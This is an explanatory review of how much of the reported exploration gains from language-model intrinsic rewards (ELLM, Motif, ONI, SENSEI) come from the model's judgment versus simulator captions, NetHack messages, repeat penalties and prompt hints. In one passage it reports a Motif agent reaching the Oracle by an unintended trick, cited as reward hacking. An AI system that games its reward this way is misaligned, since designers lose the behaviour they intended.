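# Confounds in reported exploration gains from language-model intrinsic rewards

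## What is a language-model intrinsic reward, and what gains have been reported?

A language-model intrinsic reward is an extra reward that an agent receives during training when an event occurs that a language model has judged worth bringing about. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, for environments that seldom give rewards of their own. The 2023 papers on two such methods, ELLM and Motif, reported that their agents explored games much better than agents rewarded for encountering something new. The 2024 paper on a third method, ONI, reported results close to Motif's without the gameplay data that Motif needs beforehand. It is still unclear how much of the gain came from the language model's judgment and how much from other factors introduced with it.

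### Sparse rewards and the added bonus

At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as a game screen, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and the next observation. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of discounted rewards, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

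A new policy acts more or less at random, so it can only learn if random play sometimes earns something. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, took as their hard case the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. Researchers call such a reward sparse. The common remedy is to keep the extrinsic reward, which the game itself pays, and add an intrinsic reward of the designer's own making:

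$$r_t = r^{\text{ext}}_t + \beta\, r^{\text{int}}_t$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the intrinsic bonus relative to the extrinsic (task) reward. Experimenters sometimes drop the extrinsic reward to see how an agent behaves with the intrinsic reward alone, and several of the results below come from such runs.

### Novelty bonuses: RND, NovelD and E3B

The oldest intrinsic rewards give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. If the environment has few enough states to count, the bonus can be $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ so far. In a game with detailed screens, almost every state is new, so visit counts are uninformative. RND, NovelD and E3B are three methods that address this problem.

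Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, uses two neural networks. One, the target $\bar f$, has random weights that never change. The other, the predictor $f$, trains on the observations the agent meets and learns to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the remaining error:

$$b_{\text{RND}}(s_t) = \lVert f(s_t) - \bar f(s_t) \rVert_2^2$$

The target's output is meaningless, but a network predicts it better on inputs that resemble its training data, so the error is small in familiar places and large in strange ones. An earlier family of bonuses rewarded errors in predicting the next observation. An agent with such a bonus would watch a television showing static forever, because the next frame stays unpredictable. RND avoids this because the target's output is a fixed function of the current observation. Burda and colleagues found that an RND agent with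 no extrinsic reward reached more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge.

Montezuma's Revenge starts from the same map every time. NetHack and Crafter, the games that matter most below, generate a new map for every episode (one playthrough, from start to death or time limit), while RND's memory spans the whole of training. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) measured how much this mismatch can reduce reward. Agents had to cross a series of rooms with lava for walls, and earned a bonus either for positions rarely visited in all of training or for positions new in the current episode. On a single fixed map, the mean reward was 0.99 with the training-wide bonus and 0.83 with the episodic one. With a new map each episode, the rewards were 0.00 and 0.87. In a fixed maze of corridors, the training-wide bonus did better,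 with 0.96 against 0.10. These bonuses were simple position counts, not RND, but they show that a novelty bonus can look excellent or useless depending on how long its memory lasts and how much the maps vary.

NovelD combines both kinds of memory:

$$b_{\text{NovelD}}(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \big[\,b_{\text{RND}}(s_{t+1}) - c\, b_{\text{RND}}(s_t)\,\big]_+ \cdot \mathbb{I}\big[N_e(s_{t+1}) = 1\big]$$

The first factor is the rise in RND novelty from one state to the next. The constant $c$ scales the earlier state's novelty, and the subscript plus sign replaces negative values with zero, so the agent isn't penalized for returning to familiar states. The second factor equals 1 on the first visit to a state within the episode, when the episodic count $N_e$ is 1, and 0 afterwards. In effect, the agent earns a bonus for moving from familiar states to unfamiliar ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who introduced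 NovelD, reported state-of-the-art results with it on several NetHack tasks. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) then introduced L-NovelD, a variant that incorporates language, so novelty bonuses were already using text before ELLM appeared.

The first-visit factor needs states that can recur exactly. MiniHack, a suite of small tasks built on the NetHack engine, includes a clock in every observation, so no observation ever repeats, and Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, found that standard NovelD failed there completely on the two tasks they used to examine it. Their own method, E3B, swaps the exact count for a softer one. It turns each state $s_t$ into a vector of features, $\phi_t$, and asks how far the newest vector lies from those already seen in the episode:

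$$b_{\text{E3B}}(s_t) = \phi_t^{\top} C^{-1} \phi_t \quad \text{with} \quad C = \lambda I + \sum_{i<t} \phi_i \phi_i^{\top}$$

The matrix $C$ describes an ellipse around the episode's earlier feature vectors, and the small term $\lambda I$ keeps it invertible. A vector that points in a direction the episode has hardly covered earns a large bonus. If each state had its own coordinate, the formula would reduce to $1/N_e(s)$, apart from the small term, so E3B generalises episodic counting. The features come from a network trained to predict which action led from one state to the next. The network tends to discard a clock because it doesn't help with that prediction.

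Researchers are still developing novelty bonuses. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) derives one reward that accounts for both lifetime and within-episode familiarity, and still includes RND and E3B among its baselines. But none of these formulas accounts for how useful an event is, so a new arrangement of furniture earns as much as an equally unfamiliar tool.

### ELLM: payment for reaching suggested goals

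Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) started from that objection in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. Large environments offer endless novelty, most of it irrelevant to any later task, but people playing an unfamiliar game start with common sense, such as that keys open doors and snakes are probably enemies. Language models are trained on large amounts of text that assumes such knowledge. ELLM (Exploring with LLMs) turns this knowledge into a reward in the following steps.

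1. A captioning function, which in the main experiments reads the simulator's internal state, describes in words what is around the agent.
2. The language model receives the description together with a list of available verbs and two worked examples, and suggests goals. In Crafter the model was OpenAI's Codex, and it wrote its suggestions freely.
3. The method strikes out goals that the agent has already reached in this episode.
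4. The agent acts, and a second captioning function describes what has just happened.
5. SentenceBERT, a smaller language model that turns sentences into vectors, encodes the caption $C_t$ and each remaining goal $g^i_t$. The agent receives a reward if the closest goal is close enough.

With $E$ for the encoder and $T$ for the threshold, the last step is

$$\Delta_t = \max_i \cos\!\big(E(C_t), E(g^i_t)\big), \qquad r^{\text{int}}_t = \begin{cases} \Delta_t & \text{if } \Delta_t > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

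If the model suggests chopping a tree and the next caption describes a chopped tree, the similarity is near 1 and the agent gets a reward of about 1. Walking into a bush gets no reward unless the model suggested it, even if the agent has never done it before.

The main test was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. *AutoMem* (2026) describes the standard version as having 17 actions, 22 achievements such as placing a table or eating a cow, and episodes of up to about 1,000 steps. Du and colleagues trained agents there with no extrinsic reward and counted the distinct achievements each unlocked per episode, over five seeds (independent training runs). ELLM reached about 6. RND stayed below 3, as did APT, another novelty method, which rewards states far from their nearest neighbours in memory.

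The same comparison included two other agents. Oracle (unrelated to the NetHack character) was rewarded only for sensible goals from a correct list, and reached 9. Novelty was rewarded once per episode for any verb-and-noun goal the game could express, including pointless ones like drinking a tree. It also stayed below 3, although it had hard-coded event detection and the same rule against repeats as ELLM. Novelty is therefore a much closer comparison to ELLM than RND is, and its low score is some of the better evidence that choosing among goals matters.

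Du and colleagues judged only 64.9% of the model's suggested goals to be sensible, suited to the situation and possible in the game. Of the goals that triggered a reward, 32.4% failed their test of common sense.

Du and colleagues also tested ELLM in Housekeep, a simulated household in which a robot must put misplaced objects where people would expect them. Here a different OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, answered yes or no to each pairing of an object with a place. In three of four scenes, ELLM put away more objects correctly during pretraining than the baselines did. Its success rates were much higher in the two scenes where the model recognised the largest share of correct placements (85.7% and 87.5%, against 50% and 66.7% in the other two). Du and colleagues attribute this to the model's accuracy. They may well be right, but there were only four scenes, and these contained different objects,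 so some could simply be easier.

### Motif: payment learned from preferences

ELLM needs suggestions for every situation the agent gets into, which takes a lot of compute in a long game. NetHack, a dungeon crawl, has more than 200 actions by *AutoMem*'s count, lasts 10,000 to 100,000 steps per episode, and generates a new dungeon for each one. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) kept the language model out of the training loop. It asked the model only which of two events looked better, relying on the old observation that judging is often easier than generating.

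In the annotation phase, Llama 2 (the 70-billion-parameter chat version) compared pairs of NetHack game messages from earlier agents' games. These messages, such as "The door opens.", appear on roughly 10% to 20% of screens. The model was prompted to summarise its knowledge of NetHack, analyse the two messages, and then name the better one or decline to choose. The standard prompt also included a few hints about good play: raise the score, kill monsters, collect gold, and go down the stairs.

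In the second phase a small network learned to give every message a number, $r_\phi$, that agreed with those preferences. It used the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one observation to another depends on the difference between their numbers:

$$P_\phi[o_1 \succ o_2] = \frac{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(o_1)} + e^{r_\phi(o_2)}}$$

A score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the language model prefers the higher-scoring message. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the language model's answers. When the language model gives no preference, training pushes the two scores together. For simplicity, the network's only input is the message, not the map or the character's health.

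The third phase is ordinary reinforcement learning and no longer uses Llama 2. As the agent plays, the small network scores each message, and the score becomes the intrinsic reward after two adjustments. Scores below a threshold are set to zero, and the reward for a message shrinks each time it recurs within an episode.

In NetHack, an agent trained only on Motif's intrinsic reward achieved a higher game score than an agent trained directly to maximise that score. Training on both rewards raised the score further. Klissarov and colleagues believed that deep reinforcement learning on a purely intrinsic reward had never before beaten training on the environment's own reward in a complex task where that reward comes fairly often. The agent trained only on the score rushed down the stairs and died early, while the one trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience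 levels and lived longer.

They then tested tasks with a single, distant reward. Three of these required the agent to reach the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon. On the easiest, Motif learned faster than RND, but RND's final performance was higher. On the two harder ones, Motif made significant progress, while agents trained on the extrinsic reward alone or with RND never succeeded. The last task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives deeper than the fifth level. Motif, combined with the extrinsic reward, completed it in about 30% of episodes, mostly by a trick that rarely took the agent past the first level. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites this as an example of reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfied the reward function without doing what its designers wanted. It also notes that earlier algorithms in the same environment had not found the trick.

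Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, later compared Motif's kind of reward with other ways of deriving a reward from a language model. They tested web tasks, the word game Wordle, robot control and NetHack, using ten seeds and no environment reward. Rewards based on preferences over pairs did best overall, and rewards based on similarity between embeddings, the kind of scoring ELLM uses, did worst. The study helps in choosing among language-model rewards, but it doesn't show whether they outperform a novelty bonus because it didn't include one.

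### ONI: annotation while the agent trains

Motif needs a varied collection of games to start, and its developers got theirs from agents trained on the NetHack score. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, objected that such agents are not available for a task with truly sparse rewards. Their system, ONI, takes all its messages from the agent in training. New messages join a queue, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, running on a separate machine, annotates as many as it can, newest first, without pausing the game. It often annotates 0.04% of the agent's observations or less, but many messages recur frequently.

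ONI turns these annotations into rewards in one of three ways:

- In the retrieval version the model marks each message as helpful or unhelpful, and a lookup table stores the answer. A helpful message pays 1. An unhelpful one pays 0, as does any message the model has not reached yet.
- The classification version uses the same labels to train a small network, which predicts whether a message is helpful and pays 1 when the predicted probability exceeds one half. It can therefore reward a message that resembles earlier ones without matching any of them.
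- The ranking version asks for preferences between pairs and trains a Bradley–Terry model, as Motif does, with a running average in place of statistics from a fixed dataset.

All three also give less reward for repeats. Zheng and colleagues trained each for two billion steps with five seeds. The classification version matched Motif on the score task and on reaching the third and fourth dungeon levels, but fell short on the Oracle task. With the extrinsic reward removed, it beat Motif on three of four measures of progress. Retrieval did nearly as well as classification, and ranking did not significantly improve on classification. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lookup table's strength to how often encouraging messages repeat in the early game, such as those for finding a hidden passage or killing a monster. On these tasks, Motif's fine ordering of events seems to add little over crudely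 sorting them into helpful and unhelpful.

Zheng and colleagues did not run the novelty bonuses RND, NovelD or E3B in the ONI experiments because, in earlier experiments with Motif, these bonuses had not improved on the extrinsic reward alone in the same tasks. The claim that ONI outperforms novelty bonuses therefore relies on Motif's results.

More recently, *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses language-model goals to guide an agent in Crafter and in Craftax-Classic, a reimplementation of Crafter that runs about 250 times faster. The evidence for a large gain over novelty bonuses still comes mainly from ELLM and Motif, with ONI as support for Motif.

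### What a comparison with RND compares

Each of these methods is a bundle. When a Motif agent reaches the fourth dungeon level and an RND agent does not, the two differ in the source of the reward, and also in what the reward function reads, in how it treats repeats, and in what somebody did before training began. A difference of this sort, other than the one under study, is a confound if it could produce the gain by itself. The candidates are these:

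- ELLM's captions draw on privileged information, the simulator's internal state, which an agent looking at the screen would not have.
- Motif and ONI read messages that NetHack's designers wrote to tell players that something had happened, so much of the work of picking out events was complete before a language model saw any of them.
- All three methods have a repeat penalty, and plain RND has no such rule within an episode.
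- Human hints sit in the prompts. ONI's labelling prompt goes as far as four sample messages with the right answers filled in, among them a kill and a find of gold.
- Motif drew on earlier gameplay and a large batch of annotations, neither of which appears in a plot of performance against training steps.
- The novelty bonuses may have run with poor settings, or with a memory unsuited to maps that change every episode.
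- The games may favour common sense unusually strongly, and the measures of success may favour events that have names.
- Finally, the language model may really have known which events were worth pursuing.

One can write the problem as a sum. Let $J(\text{LM}, x)$ be the performance of an agent whose reward uses the language model's judgment together with all the other components, $x$. Let $J(\varnothing, x)$ be the performance with the same components and an empty judgment, for example one that rates every message alike. And let $J_{\text{RND}}$ be the performance of the RND baseline. Then

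$$J(\text{LM}, x) - J_{\text{RND}} = \big[J(\text{LM}, x) - J(\varnothing, x)\big] + \big[J(\varnothing, x) - J_{\text{RND}}\big]$$

The headline comparisons measure the left-hand side. The claim that a language model's judgment improves exploration is about the first bracket, and the second contains the confounds. The first bracket can also change with $x$, because good judgment about messages helps little in a game that displays no messages.

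There is some reason to doubt that the second bracket is close to zero. Zheng and colleagues tested a simplified variant of ELLM on NetHack that didn't use a language model to judge anything. It summed ready-made word vectors for each game message and compared the result with the sum for one human-written sentence about killing monsters, collecting gold and taking the stairs. The reward depended on the similarity between the two sums and was smaller for repeats. On the four tasks, this method performed as well as Motif and ONI or slightly worse.

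## How much do captions taken from the simulator contribute?

Captions taken from the simulator probably don't explain ELLM's gain in Crafter by themselves. An agent with the same event detection but no language model did far worse than ELLM, and so did RND. But ELLM uses captions at every step, and Du and colleagues never tested it with captions made from the screen alone. Later methods evaluate images directly, but the best-documented of them still relies partly on the simulator.

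### From simulator state to reward

Du and colleagues wrote two captioning functions for Crafter. The first describes the agent's situation. It reads the simulator's label for every visible grid cell and lists each kind of thing once, so one tree and five trees produce the same caption. It then adds the contents of the inventory and any health reading below its maximum, so a hunger reading below 9 adds the word "hungry". The function gets the word "cow" directly from the simulator, whereas an agent with only the screen would have to learn what a cow looks like before it could connect cows with food.

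The second function describes what the agent has just done, and it is simpler. Du and colleagues had already replaced Crafter's all-purpose "do" action with separate verb-and-noun actions, so the function only has to output the action's name. A reward for eating a cow comes about like this:

1. The agent faces a cow, with grass and a tree nearby. The simulator holds the labels "cow", "grass" and "tree" for those cells, and the first function turns them into a sentence about what the agent sees and what it is facing.
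2. The language model reads the sentence and suggests "eat cow" and "chop tree".
3. The agent chooses the action "eat cow".
4. A hard-coded check confirms that there was a cow in front of the agent, and the second function outputs the caption "eat cow".
5. The caption and the suggestion are the same two words, so their similarity is 1 and the agent receives a reward of 1. "Eat cow" then leaves the list of goals until the next episode.

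SentenceBERT has almost nothing to interpret here, because the suggestion and the caption come from the same small vocabulary.

The check in step 4 tests only whether the agent tried the verb on the right object, not whether the action succeeded. If the language model suggests mining stone, an agent without a pickaxe can get the reward just by striking the stone. This seems to be rare, since Du and colleagues classed 1.1% of the rewarded goals as unsuited to the situation. The loose check can't have inflated ELLM's result either, because they counted the achievements that the game registered. If anything, it lowered the result, because the language model never suggested making a wood pickaxe, so an agent could be rewarded for hitting the stone but not for making the tool it needed.

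In Housekeep the robot has only low-level actions, such as turning, moving forward and picking up, so an action's name gives little information about what happened. Both captions come from the simulator's semantic sensor, which lists every visible object and receptacle (a place where an object can go). It also identifies the object the robot is holding and the receptacle each visible object is in. The robot's policy takes 84-by-84-pixel images as input, and the misplaced objects include a ramekin, a vase and some herring fillets. Recognising them in those images would be a hard problem in itself, and the sensor removes it. The method also keeps a list of receptacles the robot saw earlier, which the current view alone would not provide.

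The captions help ELLM but also limit it. One of the later test tasks in Crafter was to plant two plants in a row. Du and colleagues point out that no ELLM agent could have learned this in advance, because the state caption cannot describe a row.

### Captions as input to the agent

The state caption goes to both the language model and the policy network, which receives it as a vector alongside the encoded image. In the main experiments, the baselines received the same text; otherwise ELLM would have had a serious unfair advantage. Du and colleagues also ran the methods with and without the text, and it improved the results of every method.

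So captions as input can explain why ELLM beat RND only if they helped ELLM more. They may have, since a caption containing "cow" is a good predictor of a reward for eating one but much less useful for predicting an RND bonus. The score of about 6 achievements also came from agents that read object names from the simulator, so it is not comparable with results from agents that see only pixels.

*World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to ELLM, gives a rough idea of how much text contributes as input compared with reward. Its system, DLLM, trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and rewards the agent when the predicted events match goals from a language model. The paper compares DLLM with Dynalang, another world-model agent that reads text. Dynalang received all the language information,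 including the language model's goals, but only as input.

After a million steps in Crafter, Dynalang scored 16.4 on the game's overall score, which combines the success rates of the 22 achievements. DreamerV3, a world-model agent without text, scored 14.5, and DLLM scored 24.4 with GPT-3.5 and 26.4 with GPT-4. By this measure, text helped little as input and much more as the basis of a reward. But the gap almost disappears in total extrinsic reward, which was 11.5 for Dynalang, 11.7 for DreamerV3 and 12.2 to 12.4 for DLLM, with standard deviations above 1. The three systems also differ in other ways, so comparing them only roughly separates the effects of the two uses of text.

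### Captions as the basis of the reward

ELLM and the novelty bonuses differ most in what their rewards are computed from. APT measured distances between encoded states. RND, in the version that Du and colleagues used, measured prediction error on the state and the action together. Its input therefore included the action, which ELLM's event caption is based on, but RND had no check that the verb was applied to the right object.

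Du and colleagues included two controls with this check but no language model. Novelty rewarded nonsensical goals as readily as sensible ones. Uniform drew its goals at random from the same set and dropped the once-per-episode rule.

Novelty is a fair stand-in for $J(\varnothing, x)$, the performance with an empty judgment. Since Novelty and RND both stayed below 3 achievements, $J(\varnothing, x) - J_{\text{RND}}$ is somewhere near zero, and ELLM's lead comes almost entirely from the language model's judgment. This is the best evidence against the view that the simulator's captions produced the lead.

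The comparison with Novelty isn't conclusive, because ELLM's list of goals was shorter as well as more sensible. A Novelty agent standing at a tree can collect separate rewards for eating it, drinking it, attacking it, mining it and chopping it, though only chopping yields wood. With so many easy rewards within reach, the agent may have little reason to go anywhere else. A random list as short as ELLM's would have shown how much the length matters. Uniform comes closer to this, but it also lacks the repeat rule, so a poor result could come from either change. Du and colleagues plot Uniform's result but don't discuss it.

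These controls also don't show that the filter has to be a language model. Oracle beat ELLM using a correct list of goals and no language model. Crafter's modified action space has seven verbs that take an object and 19 nouns to pair them with. The simulator already names everything and detects every event, so the remaining job is to remove the absurd pairs, which a person could do by hand in an afternoon. ELLM's contribution was to do this automatically and reasonably well.

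Housekeep has a cleaner control, Novelty, which rewarded each new instance of picking up or placing an object in an episode. Du and colleagues chose it to separate the effect of the captions and the emphasis on picking and placing from that of common sense. A Novelty agent would at least learn to carry objects around, and it differed from an ELLM agent mainly in which placements earned a reward. ELLM did better in three of the four scenes, which suggests that the language model's judgment helped there. In the fourth, that judgment added no clear benefit during pretraining.

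The controls show how much the judgment helps when captions are perfect, as they were for all of these agents, but not how much of that benefit would remain with poorer captions.

Liu and colleagues varied how much information the simulator supplied in HomeGrid, a small simulated house where a robot receives tasks in words. The language model gave a correct goal 52.6% of the time in the standard setting. This rose to 61.6% when the environment also supplied the location and status of the objects relevant to the task, and to 66.9% when it supplied the same information for every object on the map, plus instructions for opening each bin. The agent's performance improved at each stage, and with full information it was about as good as with instructions that were always correct. The privileged information clearly helped, but the extra text may have helped the agent directly as well as improving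 the goals, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

In Crafter, they asked the language model for goals without describing the agent's situation. They call these goals random, although the model still had information about the kind of game. Performance fell significantly but stayed above Dynalang's. The state caption therefore seems to account for a good part of the benefit, and general knowledge of this kind of game for some of the rest.

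### A captioner trained on human descriptions

Du and colleagues knew that perfect captions are a strong assumption and tested ELLM with imperfect ones. They kept the hard-coded description of the agent's situation and replaced only the function that describes events.

The replacement used CLIP, a pretrained image model, to encode the screens before and after the action. A small network mapped the result to ten vectors, and GPT-2, an early language model, continued from these to write a caption. The small network learned from 847 human labels and 900 synthetic ones, all describing play by an agent that had already learned Crafter. The new captions were full sentences, such as "You built a sword out of wood," which match a goal like "make wood sword" less closely, so Du and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5.

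On average, the new captions missed 11% of the events that should have earned a reward, but they missed every example of chopping grass. The human labellers had described the result, collecting a sapling, and SentenceBERT didn't rate that as similar enough to "chop grass". False positives were common, especially between events that shared a word, such as "wood" or "stone". An agent that chopped a tree was also likely to satisfy the goal "chop grass". These rates are approximate because they come from between 27 and 100 examples of each event.

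Performance dropped with imperfect captions in a comparison using three seeds. Du and colleagues call ELLM "overall robust" to these captions, though they also note beside the plot that the drop was especially large for ELLM. It is fair to conclude that ELLM still worked, but "robust" seems generous because it lost more than the other methods.

The test was also easier than it sounds. Along with the two encoded screens, the small network received simulator data on what had changed in the inventory and in the set of visible objects. If wood disappears from the inventory and a sword appears, there is little left to work out from the screens.

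A filter also helped, because Du and colleagues applied the new captions only to successful actions. The simulator still determined whether anything had happened, and the captioner only had to name it. Without the filter, the captioner would also have had to recognise the steps on which nothing happened, and each false positive on those steps would have rewarded the agent for nothing. Because of the filter, the false positives only mislabelled things the agent had done, which may be why so many of them did so little damage.

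Du and colleagues also acknowledge that, in some environments, training a captioner might take more effort than collecting demonstrations or writing the reward by hand. The labelled play in their test came from a trained agent, which a new environment would not have.

Liu and colleagues used much the same design for DLLM. They kept ELLM's hard-coded state captions and trained a captioner for events, with the same inventory and object data as input. Its labels came from a modified simulator instead of from people. In HomeGrid, the screen didn't show how the robot had opened a bin, so they added icons for the action. They used trained event captions in all their experiments and had no run with perfect captions for comparison, so we can't tell how much the captioner's errors hurt performance.

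### Rewards from images

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, might remove the need for captions. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) object in *SENSEI* that robots don't come with perfect captions of states or events. Their method follows Motif but shows GPT-4 pairs of images and asks which is more interesting. A network learns a score from the answers. The agent's intrinsic reward combines this score with an uncertainty bonus, which is high where several networks' predictions of what will happen next differ.

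SENSEI was tested on two MiniHack tasks that involve fetching a key, and on Robodesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk. The main baseline was Plan2Explore, which uses the uncertainty bonus alone. This comparison is closer than ELLM against RND, because SENSEI is roughly Plan2Explore plus the image-based score. In MiniHack, with ten seeds, SENSEI picked up keys, opened locked doors and completed both tasks more often. In Robodesk, with three seeds, it interacted more with most of the objects than either Plan2Explore or RND did. Judgments of images can therefore improve exploration without captions of events.

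The simulator still helped in several places:

- In MiniHack, the prompt to GPT-4 stated in words which of the two agents had a key. Picking up the key is the main event in both tasks, so the most important fact didn't have to come from the image.
- GPT-4 sometimes mistook the entrance staircase for the exit, so Sancaktar and colleagues redrew entrance staircases as floor. They also redrew every character as a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt, because GPT-4 sometimes refused images of the default one, possibly because of its horned helmet.
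- In Robodesk, they selected the image pairs beforehand with a hand-coded rule that read the simulator's state, for example whether an object was moving. They expect that a larger set of random pairs could replace this step.

Even after that selection, the Robodesk judgments were noisy. Sancaktar and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with images from two camera angles, and kept only the 69.7% of 200,000 pairs that got the same answer both times. Some of the disagreement may have come from the models rather than the angles, since GPT-4 Turbo judged the images from one camera and GPT-4o judged those from the other.

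The SENSEI paper also replaced GPT-4 with a hand-coded judge that read the simulator's state, and concluded from the comparison that SENSEI has more to gain as vision-language models improve. Working from images therefore evidently reduces performance. But the hand-coded judge removes GPT-4's errors of judgment as well as its errors in reading the images, so the comparison can't show how much worse Motif or ELLM would perform if the same language model had to work from pixels.

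SENSEI also shows a less obvious benefit of captions: they provide definite events that a repeat penalty can apply to, however the language model scores them. Motif's repeat penalty is easy to apply because identical messages can be counted. Sancaktar and colleagues had no countable events, and when they removed the uncertainty bonus, the agent got stuck. In one MiniHack task, it fetched the key, carried it to the chest and stayed there. Standing beside the chest with a key scored well, and opening the chest would have ended the episode.

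For Crafter, the evidence about images is indirect. *CrafterDojo* (2025) introduced a model that matches video clips with text, trained on Crafter play with captions generated by rules. It matched captions to clips better than MineCLIP, a similar model trained on Minecraft videos, and better than a model trained on general web video. Crafter was designed to resemble Minecraft, so if a Minecraft model does worse on it, ready-made captioners may well struggle with it too. However, the test measured only matching, and no agents were trained on the results.

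*BALROG* (2024) had language models play Crafter themselves, and whether images helped depended on the model. Adding images to the text raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's average progress from 30.2% to 37.3%. Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters scored 31.7% on text alone, but with images it fell below the 11-billion-parameter version. These models are two years old, and playing a game is a different task from judging events in it, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do as a judge.

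More recent work tries to make errors in the judgments matter less. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that methods based on a language model's preferences need a hand-crafted translation of observations into words. It learns a score $\Phi$ from a vision-language model's preferences instead, and uses it for potential-based shaping, whose standard form rewards the change in the score:

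$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

This means that not every label has to be correct. It should also help with the problem at the chest, because the agent would gain nothing by waiting there. If the agent stays in the same state, $F$ equals $(\gamma - 1)\,\Phi(s_t)$, which is zero or slightly negative for any positive score.

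## How much do NetHack's own text messages contribute?

NetHack's messages probably account for a large part of the gap between Motif or ONI and ordinary novelty bonuses. The best evidence comes from MiniHack, where researchers based novelty bonuses on the messages without using a language model to judge them. In one task, counting messages instead of positions raised the reward from 0.00 to 0.99. It is less clear how much text alone would help an agent in the full game, which has many more messages.

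### What the messages encode

When a player acts in NetHack, the game's code computes the consequences and sometimes displays a message describing them. If the agent attacks a goblin, the code determines whether the blow lands, subtracts the damage and, if the goblin dies, removes it, adds experience points and displays "You kill the goblin!" On the map, the main change may be that one letter has disappeared, which can also happen when a monster walks out of sight. A method that learns from the map has to infer which of these happened, while the language model receives a message stating that the goblin was killed.

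Motif's reward model and ONI's classifier read only the message. On the 80% to 90% of screens that have no message, their input is blank, so they can't tell those screens apart. An event can get its own reward only if a designer wrote a message for it. ONI's ranking version is an exception because its reward model also reads the game state. It did no better than the classifier, but the two versions differ in other ways, so this result is weak evidence about the value of the extra input.

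Some messages also contain the designers' opinion of a move. In one MiniHack task, the agent has to push boulders into a river to make a bridge, and when it succeeds the game prints "You push the boulder into the water. Now you can cross it!" An agent that tries to zap an unsuitable object gets "That is a silly thing to zap." A language model needs little knowledge of NetHack to rate these two messages correctly.

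The helpful messages also follow the game score closely. The score rises when a player kills monsters, collects gold or reaches a deeper level, and these events produce messages such as "You kill the newt!", "$ - 3 gold pieces." and "You descend the stairs." Motif's reward model rated all three messages among the highest. The prompt made this more likely by naming the same three activities. On the score task, then, a reward for messages partly duplicates the extrinsic reward, though in different proportions. For example, ONI's classifier gives a reward of 1 whether the player collects a handful of gold pieces or hundreds.

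The overlap is only partial. Motif also gives high rewards to "The door opens.", "You find a hidden passage." and "With great effort you move the boulder." These events add nothing to the score themselves, but they often lead somewhere new. Klissarov and colleagues call such rewards anticipatory and suggest that they may explain much of Motif's strong performance. NetHack's designers made these events easy to recognise, but the language model still had to pick them out from many useless messages. It gave low ratings to "Unknown command 'M'." and to messages about kicking a kitten. However, Klissarov and colleagues noticed that it generally rated longer messages more highly.

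### The same input but a different reward

NetHack's messages are part of the game's normal observation, unlike ELLM's captions, which are privileged information. Human players see the messages, and the version of the game that researchers use supplies them alongside the map and the character's statistics. The policy networks in the Motif and ONI experiments receive the messages as input, even when the agent trains on the extrinsic reward alone. An agent without a language model can therefore learn to respond to a message about a locked door.

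The methods differ in whether the reward depends on the text. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, Jesse Mu and colleagues used a NovelD agent as a baseline on MiniHack. Its policy received every message as input, but its bonus was based on a small area of the map around the agent and a count of positions. If the agent killed a minotaur, the bonus could reflect the change on the map but not the message announcing the kill.

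Other novelty bonuses may use some text. The E3B baseline can evidently process messages, since Klissarov and colleagues took Motif's message encoder from it. But E3B learns its features by predicting the agent's actions, and a message that helps predict them isn't necessarily about an important event.

### Novelty bonuses based on messages

The simplest way to use the text is to count messages instead of positions. Henaff and colleagues tried this in the task with lava walls, with a new map in every episode. The agent earned nothing with a bonus based on training-wide position counts, but 0.99 when the bonus counted messages instead. They also tried KeyRoom, where the agent must pick up a key and use it to open a door. The agent didn't solve it using position counts with either kind of memory, but using message counts it earned 0.97 with training-wide memory and 0.89 with episodic memory.

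Messages weren't always better than positions. In the lava task, the reward with the episodic bonus fell from 0.87 using positions to 0.59 using messages, and results varied widely between seeds. Multiplying the training-wide and episodic bonuses fixed this, giving rewards of 0.97 in the lava task and 0.99 in KeyRoom.

Henaff and colleagues explain the difference by asking how much a feature's value changes from map to map. Let $\psi$ be the function that extracts a feature $z$, such as a position or a message, from a state. For a map $c$, with reachable states $\mathcal{S}_c$, they define

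$$V^{\star}_{\psi,c}(z) = \inf_{s \in \mathcal{S}_c:\ \psi(s) = z} V^{\star}(s)$$

Here $V^{\star}(s)$ is the reward that a perfect player could expect from state $s$ onwards, so the formula gives the lowest value of $V^{\star}$ among all states with the feature $z$. This value changes with the map if $z$ is a position, because the exit moves, but it is high on every map if $z$ is the message "The door opens!" A training-wide bonus gradually disappears for features the agent has already met, so it works best when the same features are valuable every time. Motif relies on the same property, since its reward model gives a message the same score in every dungeon.

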